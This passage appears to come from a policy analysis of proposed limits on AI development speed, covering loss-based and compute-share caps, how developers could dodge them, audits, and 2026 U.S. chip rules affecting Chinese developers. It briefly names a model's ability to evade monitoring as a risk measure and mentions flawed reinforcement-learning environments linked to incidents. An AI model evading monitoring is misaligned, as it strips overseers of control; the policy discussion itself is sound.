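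The same comparison suggests that developers could easily shift spending away from pretraining. OpenAI gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, and no limit was forcing it to do so. A developer that reached a limit on pretraining could spend the money on reinforcement learning or on finding better ways to train, as Lorica notes.

Kaplan thought this shift could also make models more dangerous. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that evidence suggests flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also argued that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as capable.

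No developer has yet worked under such a limit, so Kaplan, the chief scientist of a competitor, is predicting how developers would respond. Pachocki had also proposed using loss together with other measurements, which would close some of the gaps in a limit based on loss alone. Kaplan suggested tracking the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Under those measures, developers would still have reason to spend on pretraining, but they could no longer escape the limit by switching to reinforcement learning.

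A limit on the share of computing used for capability work has a similar weakness, since companies could relabel capability work as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything a developer does would solve this. But they prefer to exclude some safety and product work, so that companies can still use the rest of their chips, and to count doubtful cases as capability work. Dean and Larsen concede that simple logging would not hold up against companies determined to cheat, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent.

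### Money for safety and compliance

Expected rules can also raise some safety and ethics budgets. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies, safety and ethics staff described citing future laws to win funding. The review recommends that governments use this "signaling power" deliberately. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 people on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies are good evidence that staff find it useful to cite future laws, but they can't show how much money this brings in or whether that money would otherwise have gone to capability research.

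The studies also found that support for this work is still uneven. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to dedicate research teams to the government's concerns, a clearer case of officials changing what a developer's researchers work on. Some of that work may also improve capabilities, because a model that resists manipulation is easier to sell.

### When the rule limits chips

A rule on chips is harder to avoid, because developers need chips for internal use and reinforcement learning as much as for a public release. A U.S. rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in such data centers outside China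 without importing them.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad. If release times depend mainly on computing power, this estimate implies that chips abroad supply about half of the computing power Moonshot uses. The forecast is secondhand, and it describes the worst case because officials could grant some of the licenses the rule requires.

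Scale explains much of the difference from the American developers. On the same assumptions as before, a company with 10,000 H100s would need nearly a year to perform 10^26 operations, and losing half of those chips would add another year. Such a company has no spare capacity to move from serving customers to research.

Better algorithms also weaken this kind of rule. The forum post on Anthropic's statement raised the concern that if frontier models need less than 10^26 operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough to train dangerous ones. A Chinese developer that loses half its chips also has a strong reason to work on efficiency, and could recover some of the lost time that way.

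Chip controls could also help American developers by reducing competition for the same hardware. Zhou reports that Anthropic told investors such controls had already affected how the world's chip supply was divided, and that further changes could alter the price and terms of its computing power. If American companies get the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent, worldwide chip sales would not change, but capability investment would move from China to the United States.
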